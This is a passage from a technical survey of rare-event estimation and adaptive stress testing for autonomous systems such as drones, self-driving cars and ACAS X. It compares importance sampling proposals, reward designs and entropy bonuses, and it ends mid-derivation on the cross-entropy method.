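Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, put an approximation v̂ into the rule and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

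$$\hat{\pi}(x_t \mid s) = \frac{p(x_t \mid s)\, \hat{v}(s')}{\sum_{x_t'} p(x_t' \mid s)\, \hat{v}(s'')},$$

where s″ is the state that the alternative disturbance x_t′ leads to. Importance weights correct for the errors in v̂, so the estimate of μ stays right on average as long as the new rule can still produce every failure.

Even a crude v̂ can work well. In the gust example, suppose v̂ is 0.1 if the drone needs one more gust to fail, 0.01 if it needs two, and 0 if too few steps remain. This ignores how many chances the gusts have to occur, and it puts the starting failure probability at 0.01 instead of 0.028. Yet every run fails, and about nine runs give a 10% error.

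Reijsbergen and colleagues apply a more careful version of this idea to systems of repairable components, which fail when several parts are broken at once. Their program searches a graph of the system's states for the paths to failure with the fewest rare events, and uses the total probability of these paths as v̂. They prove that the relative error per run stays bounded as breakdowns become rarer. The method works well for systems that are reliable because their parts are reliable, but less well for those that depend on many redundant parts. It also requires knowing the possible transitions and how rare each one is, which a black-box simulator does not provide.

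Errors in v̂ compound over long runs. If v̂ is 1 at every failure, a failing run has the weight

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \hat{v}(s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{N} c(s_{t-1}), \qquad c(s) = \frac{\sum_{x_t} p(x_t \mid s)\, \hat{v}(s')}{\hat{v}(s)}.$$

The factor c(s) compares the estimate at a state with the average estimate one step later. It is 1 everywhere if v̂ satisfies the Bellman equation. Otherwise, small errors multiply over the steps, as they do for a proposal with many independent inputs. If every run fails and c varies independently from step to step by 20% around its mean, the relative variance per run is about 1.2 after 20 steps and 130,000 after 300. So an approximation that is good enough for a short manoeuvre can be useless for a long drive.

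Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, address the same exploding variance in networks of queues. They avoid the product by learning a single ratio between two long-run distributions of the state. This works for a queue that runs indefinitely and settles into a steady pattern, but a test run that starts at a junction and ends in a crash has no such pattern.

### Computing v on a grid

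If the states are few enough to list, a computer can solve the Bellman equation directly by *dynamic programming*. It assigns 1 to the failures and 0 to the safe endings, then works backwards. Because it starts from the failures, it does not need a random run to reach one.

Corso and colleagues used this method for a car turning left at a T-junction while other vehicles drive along the main road. They described each vehicle by its position, speed, lane and turn signal. With 15 values for position, 15 for speed and two each for lane and signal, one vehicle has 900 states and two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, which a computer can handle. The method simulates one step from each joint state for each of the other driver's seven possible disturbances, such as braking hard or signalling a turn, for a total of about 5.7 million steps. The simulator must also be able to start from any state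 on the grid. Because positions and speeds are continuous, the result is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the grid spacing.

If v depends on the time left, the table needs a copy for each time step, so its size grows in proportion to the horizon. Adding vehicles increases the size far more, since each one multiplies it by 900. Five vehicles have about 6 × 10¹⁴ joint states. Corso warned in his thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), that the size of the state space may limit state-dependent sampling.

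To handle five vehicles, Corso and colleagues split the scene into four pairs, each consisting of the car under test and one other vehicle. They solved each pair on its own grid and combined the four answers with a neural network:

$$\tilde{v}(s) = w_0(s)\, v_{\text{base}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i(s)\, v_i(s^{(i)}).$$

Here v_i is the failure probability for pair i, s⁽ⁱ⁾ is the part of the state that describes the pair, and v_base is another estimate learned from the full scene. The weights w depend on the state and sum to 1. The network's training data come from full simulations run under the current rule. Each state visited is assigned 0 if the run ended safely and otherwise the product of the remaining ratios p/π. These values average to the true v(s), so the network learns to estimate v(s) by predicting them.

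The pairs cannot capture collisions that come from interactions among several vehicles, such as one driver braking for another and blocking the car under test. A weighted average also underestimates the combined risk from independent dangers. If two vehicles each pose a 1% risk, the total risk is 1.99%, but a weighted average of the two pairs cannot exceed 1%. In both cases, the learned term v_base has to account for the missing risk.

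Splitting the scene does not reduce the number of joint disturbances. Four drivers with seven options each have 2,401 combinations per step. Corso and colleagues cut this to 28 by letting only one driver deviate at a time, and they accept that this excludes some kinds of failure. If a tester used the resulting rule as a proposal for estimating μ, the estimate would omit every crash in which two drivers deviate in the same step. Their rules caused crashes in 17% of runs with one other vehicle and 22% with four, whereas the exact rule would cause a crash in every run where one was possible.

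### Learning v from simulated runs

*Accelerated Policy Evaluation* learns v and the step rule together while the simulation runs. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, treat the disturbances as the moves of an adversary. After each step from s to s′, their program updates its estimate:

$$v(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, v(s) + \alpha\, \frac{p(x_t \mid s)}{\pi(x_t \mid s)}\, \big[r + v(s')\big].$$

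The learning rate α shrinks over time, and r is 1 if s′ is a failure and 0 otherwise. Because r already accounts for the failure, v is set to 0 in all final states. The ratio corrects for having drawn the disturbance from π. The program then resets the probability of that disturbance to p(x_t | s)[r + v(s′)]/v(s), but never below a small positive constant, and rescales the probabilities. The constant keeps the program trying a disturbance even if its first few trials happen to be harmless.

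Xu and colleagues prove that v and π both converge to the exact answers when the program stores them in a table with one entry per state, but their theorem gives no rate of convergence. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004, the method settled after about 8,900 simulated steps, compared with 78,300 for plain sampling, and their results agreed to within about 2%.

For continuous states, Xu and colleagues replaced the table for v with a Gaussian process, a regression method that can learn from little data. They represented the rule with a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution. The theorem does not cover this version. They tested it on a car turning left in front of another, with a true crash probability of 1.70 × 10⁻⁶. To make some crashes occur early, they began with a wider distribution of the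 other driver's actions. After about 1,000 runs, three quarters of the simulations ended in a crash.

The estimates of μ were less impressive. Over five repetitions they averaged 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is larger than the true value. That is still a good result for 1,000 runs, since plain sampling would need about 1.8 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one crash. A version that divided the continuous states into cells averaged 2.4 × 10⁻³, over a thousand times too high. In a simulated moon landing with a failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻³, the estimates from the continuous version varied three times as much as those from plain sampling.

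The trouble arises partly because Xu and colleagues read μ directly from the learned v(s₀), so any error in that value becomes an error in their estimate of μ. A tester could instead freeze the learned rule, use it as a proposal for fresh runs, and estimate μ from those runs with importance weights, which would correct for the errors in v.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* uses weighted runs for its final estimate and presents two ways to find the rule. The value-based version trains a neural network to predict Q(s, x_t), the probability of failure after disturbance x_t in state s. Under deterministic dynamics this equals v(s′), but the network can estimate it without first simulating each candidate disturbance. If there are only a few possible disturbances, the program computes the rule directly from Q. If disturbances are continuous, it trains a normal distribution,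 whose centre and width depend on the state, to match the rule. The policy-gradient version adjusts the proposal without estimating v, making the failures it has found more likely in proportion to their importance weights. Both versions start with a looser definition of failure and tighten it during training.

In the test, a controller balances an inverted pendulum for 20 steps against random torques, and the pendulum can fall left or right. The failure probability was 2.53 × 10⁻⁵ when the torques had five possible values and 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ when they were continuous. With 50,000 runs, plain sampling produces about one failure on average, and its average error was about 100%. The value-based version had average errors between 30% and 56%. The policy-gradient version's lowest average error was 11% with five torque values and 10% with continuous torques. The experiment could not detect errors much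 smaller than these, because the reference probabilities came from 5 million plain runs with only about 100 failures and so have an error of 9 or 10% themselves.

With continuous torques and a single proposal, the policy-gradient version underestimated μ by 51%. The proposal tended to find falls to one side only. When the pendulum stands upright, strong torques in either direction make failure more likely, so the exact rule has two peaks, which a normal distribution fits poorly. Adding a second proposal let each specialise in one side and reduced the average error to 10%. In the value-based version, neither proposal specialised in one side, which Corso and his co-authors suspect is one reason it did worse.

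Neural networks also have difficulty learning very small probabilities. In a side experiment, the team trained a network to predict the probability of failure from each state, hoping to stabilise the policy-gradient version, but the results got worse. They suggest that the network could not represent such small numbers well. The step rule depends on ratios of v, so it matters whether a disturbance leads to a state with v = 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. But networks usually learn by minimising squared error, and the squared error from confusing those two values is negligible compared with that from an error of 0.1 in a state close to failure.

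Both versions failed in early trials with high-dimensional disturbances. Delecki and colleagues add that the policy-gradient estimate has too much variance over long horizons, because it weights each run by a product with one factor per time step. They instead fit a state-dependent proposal to failures using a method that does not require v.

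## What adaptive stress testing optimises

AST searches only for the most likely input sequence that leads to failure, so it does not need the probability of failure from every state. Like the step rule, it chooses one disturbance at a time.

Lee and colleagues set up this search as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At every step a program chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. In AST the actions are the disturbances, so the program, or searcher, controls the gusts, the sensor errors and the other drivers. For each disturbance it receives the logarithm of the original probability, ln p(x_t | s_t). The run ends when the system fails or time runs out, and a run that ends safely costs a penalty c(x). The total reward is

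$$G(x) = \sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid s_t) - c(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \notin F\} = \ln p(x) - c(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \notin F\}.$$

The logarithms add up to ln p(x) because the step probabilities multiply to p(x). Failing runs receive no penalty, so p(x) alone determines their ranking, and the highest-ranked one is the mode of p(x | F). The severity of a failure does not affect the reward, so a head-on collision between two aircraft gets no extra reward over a pass 400 feet apart at the same altitude.

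The penalty usually includes a hint based on the distance to failure. If every safe run receives the same penalty, a searcher that has not yet found a failure can improve its score only by choosing more likely disturbances, which often lead away from failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn of this problem. They use Go-Explore, which records the states it has reached and returns to them to explore further. It found failures without a distance hint in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

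Lipkis and Agogino give the hint at every step, as a reward proportional to the reduction in distance to failure, d(s) − d(s′). Over a run, these differences add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. Every failing run ends at distance zero, so the hint adds the same amount to each and doesn't change their ranking. A safe run loses reward in proportion to its final distance, as it would if the hint came only at the end, but the searcher gets the information sooner.

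### How large the penalty has to be

The penalty stands in for the strict requirement that the run end in failure. If it is too small, an uneventful safe run can beat every failure. Let x* be the likeliest failure. It has the highest total reward only if every safe sequence x satisfies

$$c(x) > \ln\frac{p(x)}{p(x^*)}.$$

A constant penalty C must therefore exceed the difference in log density between the most likely safe sequence and the most likely failure. If the disturbances are independent and standard normal, and a run with no disturbances is safe, this means C > b²/2, where b is the distance from zero to the nearest failing sequence. For the drone that fails when two gusts add up to more than 4.24, the nearest failure has two gusts of 2.12, so b = 3 and C must exceed 4.5. With C = 4, a calm flight would score 0.5 more than the most likely failure, and a perfect search would return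 the calm flight.

A tester doesn't know p(x*) in advance but can use any known failure x₁ to set the penalty C. No failure is more likely than x*, so C is large enough if it exceeds the log of the ratio of the most likely sequence's probability, failing or not, to p(x₁).

Lee and colleagues require only that the gap between the bonus for a failure and the penalty for a miss be "sufficiently large." Their derivation also replaces the sum of logarithms with the product p(x) but leaves the other terms unchanged. This preserves the ranking of failing runs, but not the comparison between failing and safe runs. Lipkis and Agogino write that replacing the constraint with a penalty does not change the optimum, but this is true only if the penalty and bonus are large enough.

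In practice, testers choose very large penalties. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance to failure for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. With normal disturbances and a log-probability reward, 10,000 is enough for any failure within 141 standard deviations of zero. For ACAS X, the paper lists an infinite penalty, which always preserves the optimum. But an infinite penalty makes a searcher's average reward minus infinity if it draws disturbances at random and even one run in a million ends safely. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) uses a very large negative number instead.

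A large finite penalty can also lead such a searcher to aim well inside the failure region, where failure is certain. If 1% of its runs end safely, a penalty of 10,000 lowers its average reward by 100, so avoiding those runs raises the average even if the log-probability of its runs falls by dozens of units.

### Rewards that only resemble the log-probability

Some AST programs replace ln p(x_t | s_t) with a function of the *Mahalanobis distance* M, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance is from its mean. For a normal distribution, the log-density is a constant minus M²/2. The crosswalk study by Koren and colleagues uses −ln(1 + M) instead, and *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses −M. All three functions rank the disturbances within one step in the same order, but they can rank whole sequences differently.

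For the drone with two gusts, a penalty of M²/2 per step gives the lowest total penalty for reaching 4.24 when both gusts are 2.12. With a penalty of M, every split between two gusts in the same direction gives the same total. With ln(1 + M), a single gust of 4.24 and one calm step give the lowest total, 1.66 compared with 2.28 for two equal gusts. But that sequence is about 90 times less likely than the equal gusts under the original distribution. A search with this reward therefore favours failures with a few violent disturbances, even where many mild ones would be more probable.

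Discounting has a similar effect. Reinforcement learning programs often multiply each reward by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps into the run and γ is slightly below 1. Lee and colleagues set γ = 1 so that the total equals ln p(x). Both crosswalk studies use 0.99, so the last disturbance of a 50-step run counts 61% as much as the first, and unlikely disturbances are penalised less towards the end. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) returns to the log-probability and γ = 1.

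### Tree search over random seeds

Because the ACAS X program hides its internal state, the searcher picks a random seed for each step instead of the disturbance itself, and the list of seeds so far stands in for the state. Lee and colleagues search these lists with a version of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the choices it has tried. Every iteration simulates one encounter from the beginning:

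1. At a list already in the tree, the program checks how many different seeds it has tried there. After N visits it allows about 0.5 × N^0.85 of them. If it is below the limit, it tries a new one.
2. Otherwise it picks the known seed with the highest value of Q + 100√(ln N / n), where Q is the average total reward that followed this seed and n is the number of times the program has tried it. The second term favours seeds with few trials.
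3. When it reaches a list that is not in the tree, it adds the list and finishes the run with random seeds, which amounts to drawing the remaining disturbances from the original distribution.
4. It updates the averages along the path and saves the whole sequence if its total reward is the highest so far.

Lee and colleagues used 2,000 iterations for two aircraft. With that many, the program can try about 320 seeds at the first step, visiting each about six times on average. Unless the search concentrates on a few of these seeds, it collects little information about which seeds to choose later in the run, and most of the later disturbances are random draws.

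Seeds also have no meaningful order. Seed 1,001 produces a disturbance unrelated to that of seed 1,000, so the program cannot slightly adjust a good disturbance. A single seed sets all the numbers in a step, including those that have nothing to do with the failure. In the crosswalk study, tree search could not bring irrelevant sensor noise down to zero. Its best sequence in the first scenario scored −131, and the same sequence without the noise would have scored −71.

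### Deep reinforcement learning with a visible state

When the searcher can observe the simulator's state, a neural network can choose the disturbances. In the crosswalk study, a car approaches one or two pedestrians. The network receives their positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution over six numbers per pedestrian (two accelerations and four sensor errors). The program draws disturbances from this distribution and runs a batch of simulations. It then estimates each disturbance's *advantage*, which is how much better the rest of the run went than the average from that state, and adjusts the network to make disturbances with a positive advantage more likely. The algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), limits the KL divergence between the old and new distributions so that one misleading batch cannot change the network too much.

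Unlike seeds, these disturbances can change gradually, and the network applies what it learns in one state to similar ones. It scored −62, −1.7 and −52 in the three scenarios, while tree search scored −131, −38 and −161. Koren and colleagues also report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but this comparison is doubtful because they multiplied tree search's average number of steps to a first collision by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. Without that factor, tree search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps, and the network took 0.8 million, 0.8 million and 1 million. Tree search therefore needed about 6 and 16 times as many steps as the network in the first and third scenarios, but the network needed about 40 times as many in the second, which was the easiest. The network's count also includes the steps spent improving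 the failure as well as finding it.

The network in the later crosswalk study by Koren and Kochenderfer does not need the state as an input. It takes the previous disturbance and the starting conditions, and it is recurrent, meaning that it keeps a memory from step to step. One trained network covers a continuous range of starting conditions, such as a car between 26 and 44 metres from the crosswalk, whereas the earlier version needed a new network for each starting condition.

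Koren and colleagues added the *backward algorithm*, which improves on a known failure. Training begins near the end of the failing sequence, where only a few disturbances remain to choose, and the starting point moves earlier as the network succeeds. They used failures from a crude simulator to find failures in a more detailed one. In a test where the two simulators had different time steps, this cut the number of steps run in the detailed simulator from 44,800 to between 15,000 and 20,000.

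The three searches in that test ended at failures with total rewards of −746, −795 and −820. If these are log-probabilities, as the definition of the reward implies, the most likely failure is about 10³² times as likely as the least likely. The step counts run only to the first failure, and further training might have narrowed the gap, but a tester who stops at the first failure may have one that is far from the mode.

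### Searching for failures of one system and not another

*Differential AST* compares two systems, such as the new and old versions of a piece of software. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators in parallel from the same seeds. The searcher receives a reward when the system under test fails and an equal penalty when the baseline fails. They used this method to look for encounters in which ACAS X fails to prevent a near collision but TCAS succeeds. The tree search needs no changes, because two simulators that take the same seeds act as one larger simulator.

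The total reward includes the log-probabilities from both simulators. While the two systems behave alike, the disturbances are the same in both, so the log-probabilities sum to 2 ln p(x), which ranks sequences in the same order as ln p(x). After the systems diverge, the same seed can produce different disturbances in the two simulators, because the pilot model depends on the state.

The reward also includes the baseline's miss distance, which biases the search toward encounters in which the baseline escapes by a wide margin. If the distance is in feet and the disturbances are the same in both simulators, one extra foot of baseline miss distance offsets the penalty for a sequence that is 1.6 times less likely. The optimum is therefore not exactly the most likely sequence in which only the system under test fails. A fixed reward for any safe outcome of the baseline would remove this bias.

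### What the likeliest failure tells a tester

Koren and colleagues point out that the most likely failure gives a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. The bound applies to single sequences. If there are finitely many of them, the failure probability μ satisfies

$$p(x^*) \le \mu \le |F|\,p(x^*),$$

where |F| is the number of failing sequences. For three failing sequences whose likeliest has probability 0.01, this puts μ between 0.01 and 0.03. With seven possible disturbances in each of 20 steps, |F| could be as large as 8 × 10¹⁶, and the upper bound says almost nothing. It also requires the search to have found the true mode. The probability of any failure the search finds is a valid lower bound on μ, but an upper bound based on a less likely failure than x* may be too low.

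For continuous disturbances, p(x*) is a density, which does not bound μ by itself. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near collision and describe such values as unnormalised measures of likelihood. The value depends on the units. Expressing a climb rate in feet per minute instead of feet per second divides the density by 60 at every step. The choice of units can also change which failure ranks as most likely, because AST stops each run at failure, and an encounter that fails after 36 seconds has fewer factors in its density than one that fails after 48. A tester can stop the units from affecting the ranking by extending every failing run to the same length with the most likely remaining disturbances.

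The mode can belong to the less common kind of failure, as in the example of one likely failing sequence and a thousand rarer ones. With continuous inputs, this happens when the peak around the mode is narrow. If a system fails when one standard normal input lands between 3 and 3.01, or when another exceeds 3.5, the first kind of failure has a peak probability density about five times as high, but the second is about five times as common.

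In high dimensions even a single, simple failure region has a mode that looks unlike its typical failures. Let x consist of 300 independent standard normal numbers, and let the system fail when the first exceeds 3. At the mode, the first number is 3 and the other 299 are zero. In a typical failure, the first number is about 3.3 and the others vary as freely as in any other run. The average square of a standard normal number is 1, so each free number lowers the log-density by half a unit on average:

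$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(x^*) - \ln p(x) \,\big|\, F\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\times 299 + 0.9 \approx 150.$$

The typical failure is about 10⁶⁵ times less likely than the mode and lies about 17 standard deviations from it in input space. Such failures account for nearly all of p(x | F) because there are so many of them. The gap in natural-log density averages about 150, with a standard deviation of only about 12, so a tester drawing from p(x | F) would in practice never see a failure near the mode.

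The mode has limits as a starting point for sampling. Lipkis and Agogino write that starting there places their Markov chain in the region of highest probability mass. The mode has the highest density, but in high dimensions most of the mass is elsewhere, so the chain has to move away from the mode before its draws become typical. The distinction hardly matters in their first example, a drone subject to five random changes in altitude, because most of the mass is only about three units from the mode.

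The mode helps an engineer find the cause of a failure because all the irrelevant disturbances are zero and the one that matters stands out. In a typical failure, that disturbance is hard to pick out among 299 others.

### Turning the search into a sampler

An AST search settles on one sequence because nothing in its reward favours variety. We can change this with a bonus for *entropy*, H(q) = −E[ln q(x)], which measures how spread out a distribution is. Let the searcher choose a whole distribution q over failing sequences and maximise

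$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)] + \tau H(q),$$

where τ is the weight of the bonus. Define

$$q_\tau(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\,p(x)^{1/\tau}}{Z_\tau},$$

with Z_τ the constant that makes it integrate to 1. Substituting this into J gives

$$J(q) = \tau \ln Z_\tau - \tau D(q \,\|\, q_\tau).$$

The KL divergence D is zero when q = q_τ and positive otherwise, so q_τ is the optimum. At τ = 1, q_τ is the failure distribution p(x | F). As τ goes to 0, it concentrates on the mode.

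*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews the result that, if the actions fully determine what happens, maximising reward plus entropy produces sequences with probability proportional to the exponential of their total reward. In AST the total reward of a failing run is ln p(x), so under these conditions failing runs would be produced with probability proportional to p(x).

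The example with one failing sequence of probability 10⁻⁶ and a thousand of probability 10⁻⁸ each shows how much the weight matters. The last column gives the spread of a standard normal disturbance that does not affect the failure.

| Entropy weight τ | Share of draws that are the likeliest sequence | Standard deviation of an irrelevant disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 1 |
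| 0.5 | 90.9% | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 0.32 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 is enough to turn a rare kind of failure into the dominant one. Programmers often add a small bonus to keep a search from settling too early, but this produces variations on the mode rather than a sample of failures.

The bonus is easy to add one step at a time. At τ = 1 the searcher receives ln p(x_t | s_t) − ln π(x_t | s_t), where π is its own probability of choosing that disturbance. The total reward of a failing run is then ln[p(x)/q(x)], the logarithm of its importance weight. The best achievable future reward from state s becomes

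$$V(s) = \ln \sum_{x_t} p(x_t \mid s)\, e^{V(s')}.$$

This is the logarithm of the Bellman equation for the failure probability, so V(s) = ln v(s), and the exact step rule is the best way to choose disturbances. Ordinary AST takes the largest term instead of the sum. At the start, V(s₀) = ln μ, the logarithm of the failure probability. Any distribution over failures other than the one the exact step rule produces has a lower average reward, so a sampler's average reward is a lower bound on ln μ.

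The penalty now has to meet a different condition. With a constant penalty C and τ = 1, safe runs keep a weight of e^(−C) relative to failing ones, so the share of runs that fail is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + (1-\mu)e^{-C}}.$$

For half the runs to fail, C must be about ln(1/μ), where μ is the failure probability. This is 20.7 when μ is 10⁻⁹. Increasing C by 4.6 from there raises the share of runs that fail to 99%.

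Entropy alone does not guarantee that a practical searcher finds every kind of failure. A distribution that perfectly covers only a share w of the failures scores ln(1/w) less than the optimum. Missing one of two equally common kinds of failure lowers the score by only 0.69, while sending even a few runs to safe outcomes can lower it far more. A network that outputs a single normal distribution at each step may therefore converge on one kind of failure.

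Levine's result also requires that the simulator have no randomness of its own. If it does, standard entropy-based methods average the logarithms of the possible outcomes. Suppose a final coin toss decides between failure, which has no penalty, and a penalty of 20. The correct value is ln ½, or about −0.69, but these methods assign −10 and so avoid a disturbance that leads to failure half the time. AST normally meets the requirement because the searcher controls all the randomness.

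None of the AST solvers above is reported to use an entropy bonus. Tree search includes a term that favours seldom-tried seeds, but it depends on visit counts and its influence fades as the search proceeds. Both crosswalk studies list a discount factor and a step size for TRPO but no entropy weight. Koren and colleagues also list no entropy weight for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a related method. TRPO and PPO limit how fast the policy changes, which delays its collapse onto one sequence but does not alter the optimum.

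Lipkis and Agogino use tree search in one example and PPO in the other, and they don't give an entropy weight either. They mention that other AST work has used soft actor-critic, which does maximise entropy, but they don't say at what weight. To find τ, a tester also has to know how the program scales its rewards. For example, if the program divides all rewards by 100, an entropy bonus of weight 0.01 is equivalent to τ = 1.

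### Rewards for more varied failures

Researchers have mostly tried to find more varied failures by changing the reward in other ways. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tested two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians. They used tree search to find 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian walked into or too close to a car that had already stopped. They then added a bonus for each failure whose path differed from those already found. They compared two paths by dividing each into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between the centres of matching segments.

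With the bonus, 15 of the 25 failures were still of the first kind. In four others the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed too closely, both faults an engineer can fix. The counts depend on the size of the bonus and on how many failures the tester requests, so they do not estimate how often each kind occurs. An entropy bonus at τ = 1 would instead produce each kind in proportion to its probability, so a kind that accounts for one failure in a thousand would rarely appear among 25 draws.

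Corso and colleagues also changed the definition of failure. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that determine whether a car responded properly to danger, and counted a crash only if the car had broken these rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In most of the crashes that the modified search found, the car had responded improperly in over a quarter of the time steps, whereas the standard search mostly found crashes in which the car was not at fault. This change fits the mathematics of AST better than the bonus for variety does, because it replaces F with a smaller set and the search still looks for the most likely sequence in that set.

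*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) drops the probability model. People labelled simulated traffic situations as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. The searcher's reward at each step uses the predicted danger instead of the log-probability. When the network is unsure, the prediction is mixed with a measure based on the distance to the car ahead. On a simulated motorway, the median share of time steps that violated the driving rules rose from 21% to 32% in one of two test configurations.

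Du and Driggs-Campbell compared this with a search guided only by the distance measure, so their result is not evidence of an improvement over the usual AST reward. They call the new failures more diverse because the share of dangerous states varied more from run to run, but that variation does not mean the search found more kinds of failure. Because p(x) no longer appears in the reward, the search can return a crash that would almost never happen on a real road.

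## Fitting a proposal to the failure distribution

An AST search ends with one likely failure, but importance sampling needs a proposal that covers all failures. The simplest way to turn that one failure into a proposal is to keep the original noise and centre it on the failure. In 2023, Lipkis and Agogino did this by drawing a disturbance from the original distribution at each step and adding x*_t, the disturbance the search chose for that step. The result has density p(x_t − x*_t), which is centred on x*_t if the original noise has mean zero.

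Moving only the proposal's centre avoids the problem that the mode looks unlike a typical failure. In the earlier example, the system fails when the first of 300 standard normal numbers exceeds 3. Recentring on the mode shifts the first number and leaves the other 299 as variable as before, so the relative variance per run is 3.4, the same as for N(3, 1) in one dimension.

This works only if the search has removed the irrelevant disturbances. For standard normal noise, an irrelevant offset of size a multiplies 1 + V by exp(a²). If each of the 299 irrelevant numbers is off by 0.2, the total factor is about 160,000. Failures from tree search give a larger factor, because most of their later disturbances are random draws with a typical size of 1. Lipkis and Agogino (2025) acknowledge that the variance grows with the number of disturbances and the length of the run, and can push an estimated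 probability above 1. They then switched from importance sampling to Markov chain methods.

A trained AST policy can replace the fixed sequence. In the version that Lipkis and Agogino presented in their conference slides, each disturbance comes from

$$q(x_t \mid s_t) = \varepsilon\, p(x_t) + (1-\varepsilon)\, p\big(x_t - \pi^*(s_t)\big),$$

where π*(s) is the disturbance that the policy chooses in state s and ε is the share of disturbances left unshifted. A fixed sequence always pushes the system along the same path, but a policy reacts to where the system is. If random gusts have already carried a drone to the left, the policy can go on pushing it left. One policy can therefore lead to several kinds of failure. In a runway test with a known answer, the estimate was within one standard error of the truth.

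### Mixing at every step or once per run

The unshifted share ε is there to limit the weights. No single step can have a ratio p/q above 1/ε, because q is at least εp. But the program decides afresh at every step whether to shift, and the weight of a run is the product of its T step ratios. The bound for a whole run is therefore only

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \le \varepsilon^{-T}.$$

With ε = 0.1 and 20 steps, this allows weights of up to 10²⁰.

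The tester can instead decide once, at the start of each run, whether to shift all of its disturbances or none. For a fixed sequence x*, the proposal is then

$$q(x) = \varepsilon \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t) + (1-\varepsilon)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t - x^*_t), \qquad \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Now no weight exceeds 10, however long the run.

The difference matters most for failures unlike the one the search found. Suppose that 20 standard normal gusts push a drone sideways, and that it fails if they add up to more than 13.4 in either direction. The most likely failure to the right consists of 20 gusts of 0.67. Its mirror image to the left is equally likely in operation, but a proposal centred on the rightward failure rarely produces it. The weight of the mirror image is about 730,000 without mixing, 116,000 with mixing at every step, and 10 with mixing once per run.

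To combine k failures from AST, Lipkis and Agogino pick one at random for each run and centre the noise on it throughout. They weight the run by p(x) divided by the average of the k densities centred on these failures. They explain the choice with an example of two failures, one in which every disturbance is +1 and another in which every disturbance is −1. Switching between them at every step would produce disturbances centred on zero, which lead to neither failure.

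### Two directions of the KL divergence

Recentring matches the proposal to the peak of the failure distribution but not to its shape. To do better, a tester can take a family of proposals with adjustable parameters and look for the member closest to p(x | F). The result depends on the direction in which the tester measures the KL divergence. The *forward* divergence averages over failures, and the *reverse* divergence averages over draws from the proposal:

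$$D\big(p(\cdot\mid F)\,\|\,q\big) = \int p(x\mid F)\ln\frac{p(x\mid F)}{q(x)}\,dx, \qquad D\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid F)\big) = \int q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x\mid F)}\,dx.$$

Suppose a system has two equally common kinds of failure. A proposal that reproduces one kind perfectly and never produces the other has an infinite forward divergence but a reverse divergence of only ln 2 (about 0.69). A second proposal that reproduces both kinds perfectly but uses half its runs on safe inputs has a forward divergence of ln 2 and an infinite reverse divergence. The second proposal is far better for estimating μ, because it only doubles the number of runs needed, whereas the first gives half the true probability.

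AST with an entropy bonus minimises the reverse divergence, which is one reason it may converge on a single kind of failure. This divergence is convenient because the tester can estimate it from draws of the current proposal. But if the proposal never produces a kind of failure, those draws contain no sign of it.

Suppose the input x is a standard normal number and the system fails when |x| exceeds 3, so that μ is 0.0027. Among normal proposals, the one with the smallest forward divergence has mean 0 and standard deviation 3.29. It covers both failure regions and the gap between them, and 36% of its draws fail. Its relative variance per run is about 10, so estimating μ with a 10% error takes about 1,000 runs, compared with 37,000 for plain sampling. If the tester softens the boundary of F slightly to make the reverse divergence finite, minimizing that divergence gives a proposal concentrated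 on one side, around 3 or around −3.

### The cross-entropy method

The forward divergence has an average over failures in it, and the tester starts with no failures. The *cross-entropy method* solves this problem in stages. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, derives it from the ideal proposal. Let q_θ be a proposal with parameters θ. In the forward divergence, only the term with ln q_θ depends on θ, so minimising the divergence means solving

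$$\max_\theta \int p(x \mid F)\,\ln q_\theta(x)\,dx \;=\; \max_\theta \frac{1}{\mu}\int \mathbf{1}\{x\in F\}\,p(x)\,\ln q_\theta(x)\,dx.$$

The factor 1/μ does not affect which θ is best, so the tester can drop it. Importance sampling then turns the remaining integral into a sum over draws from the current proposal q_k:

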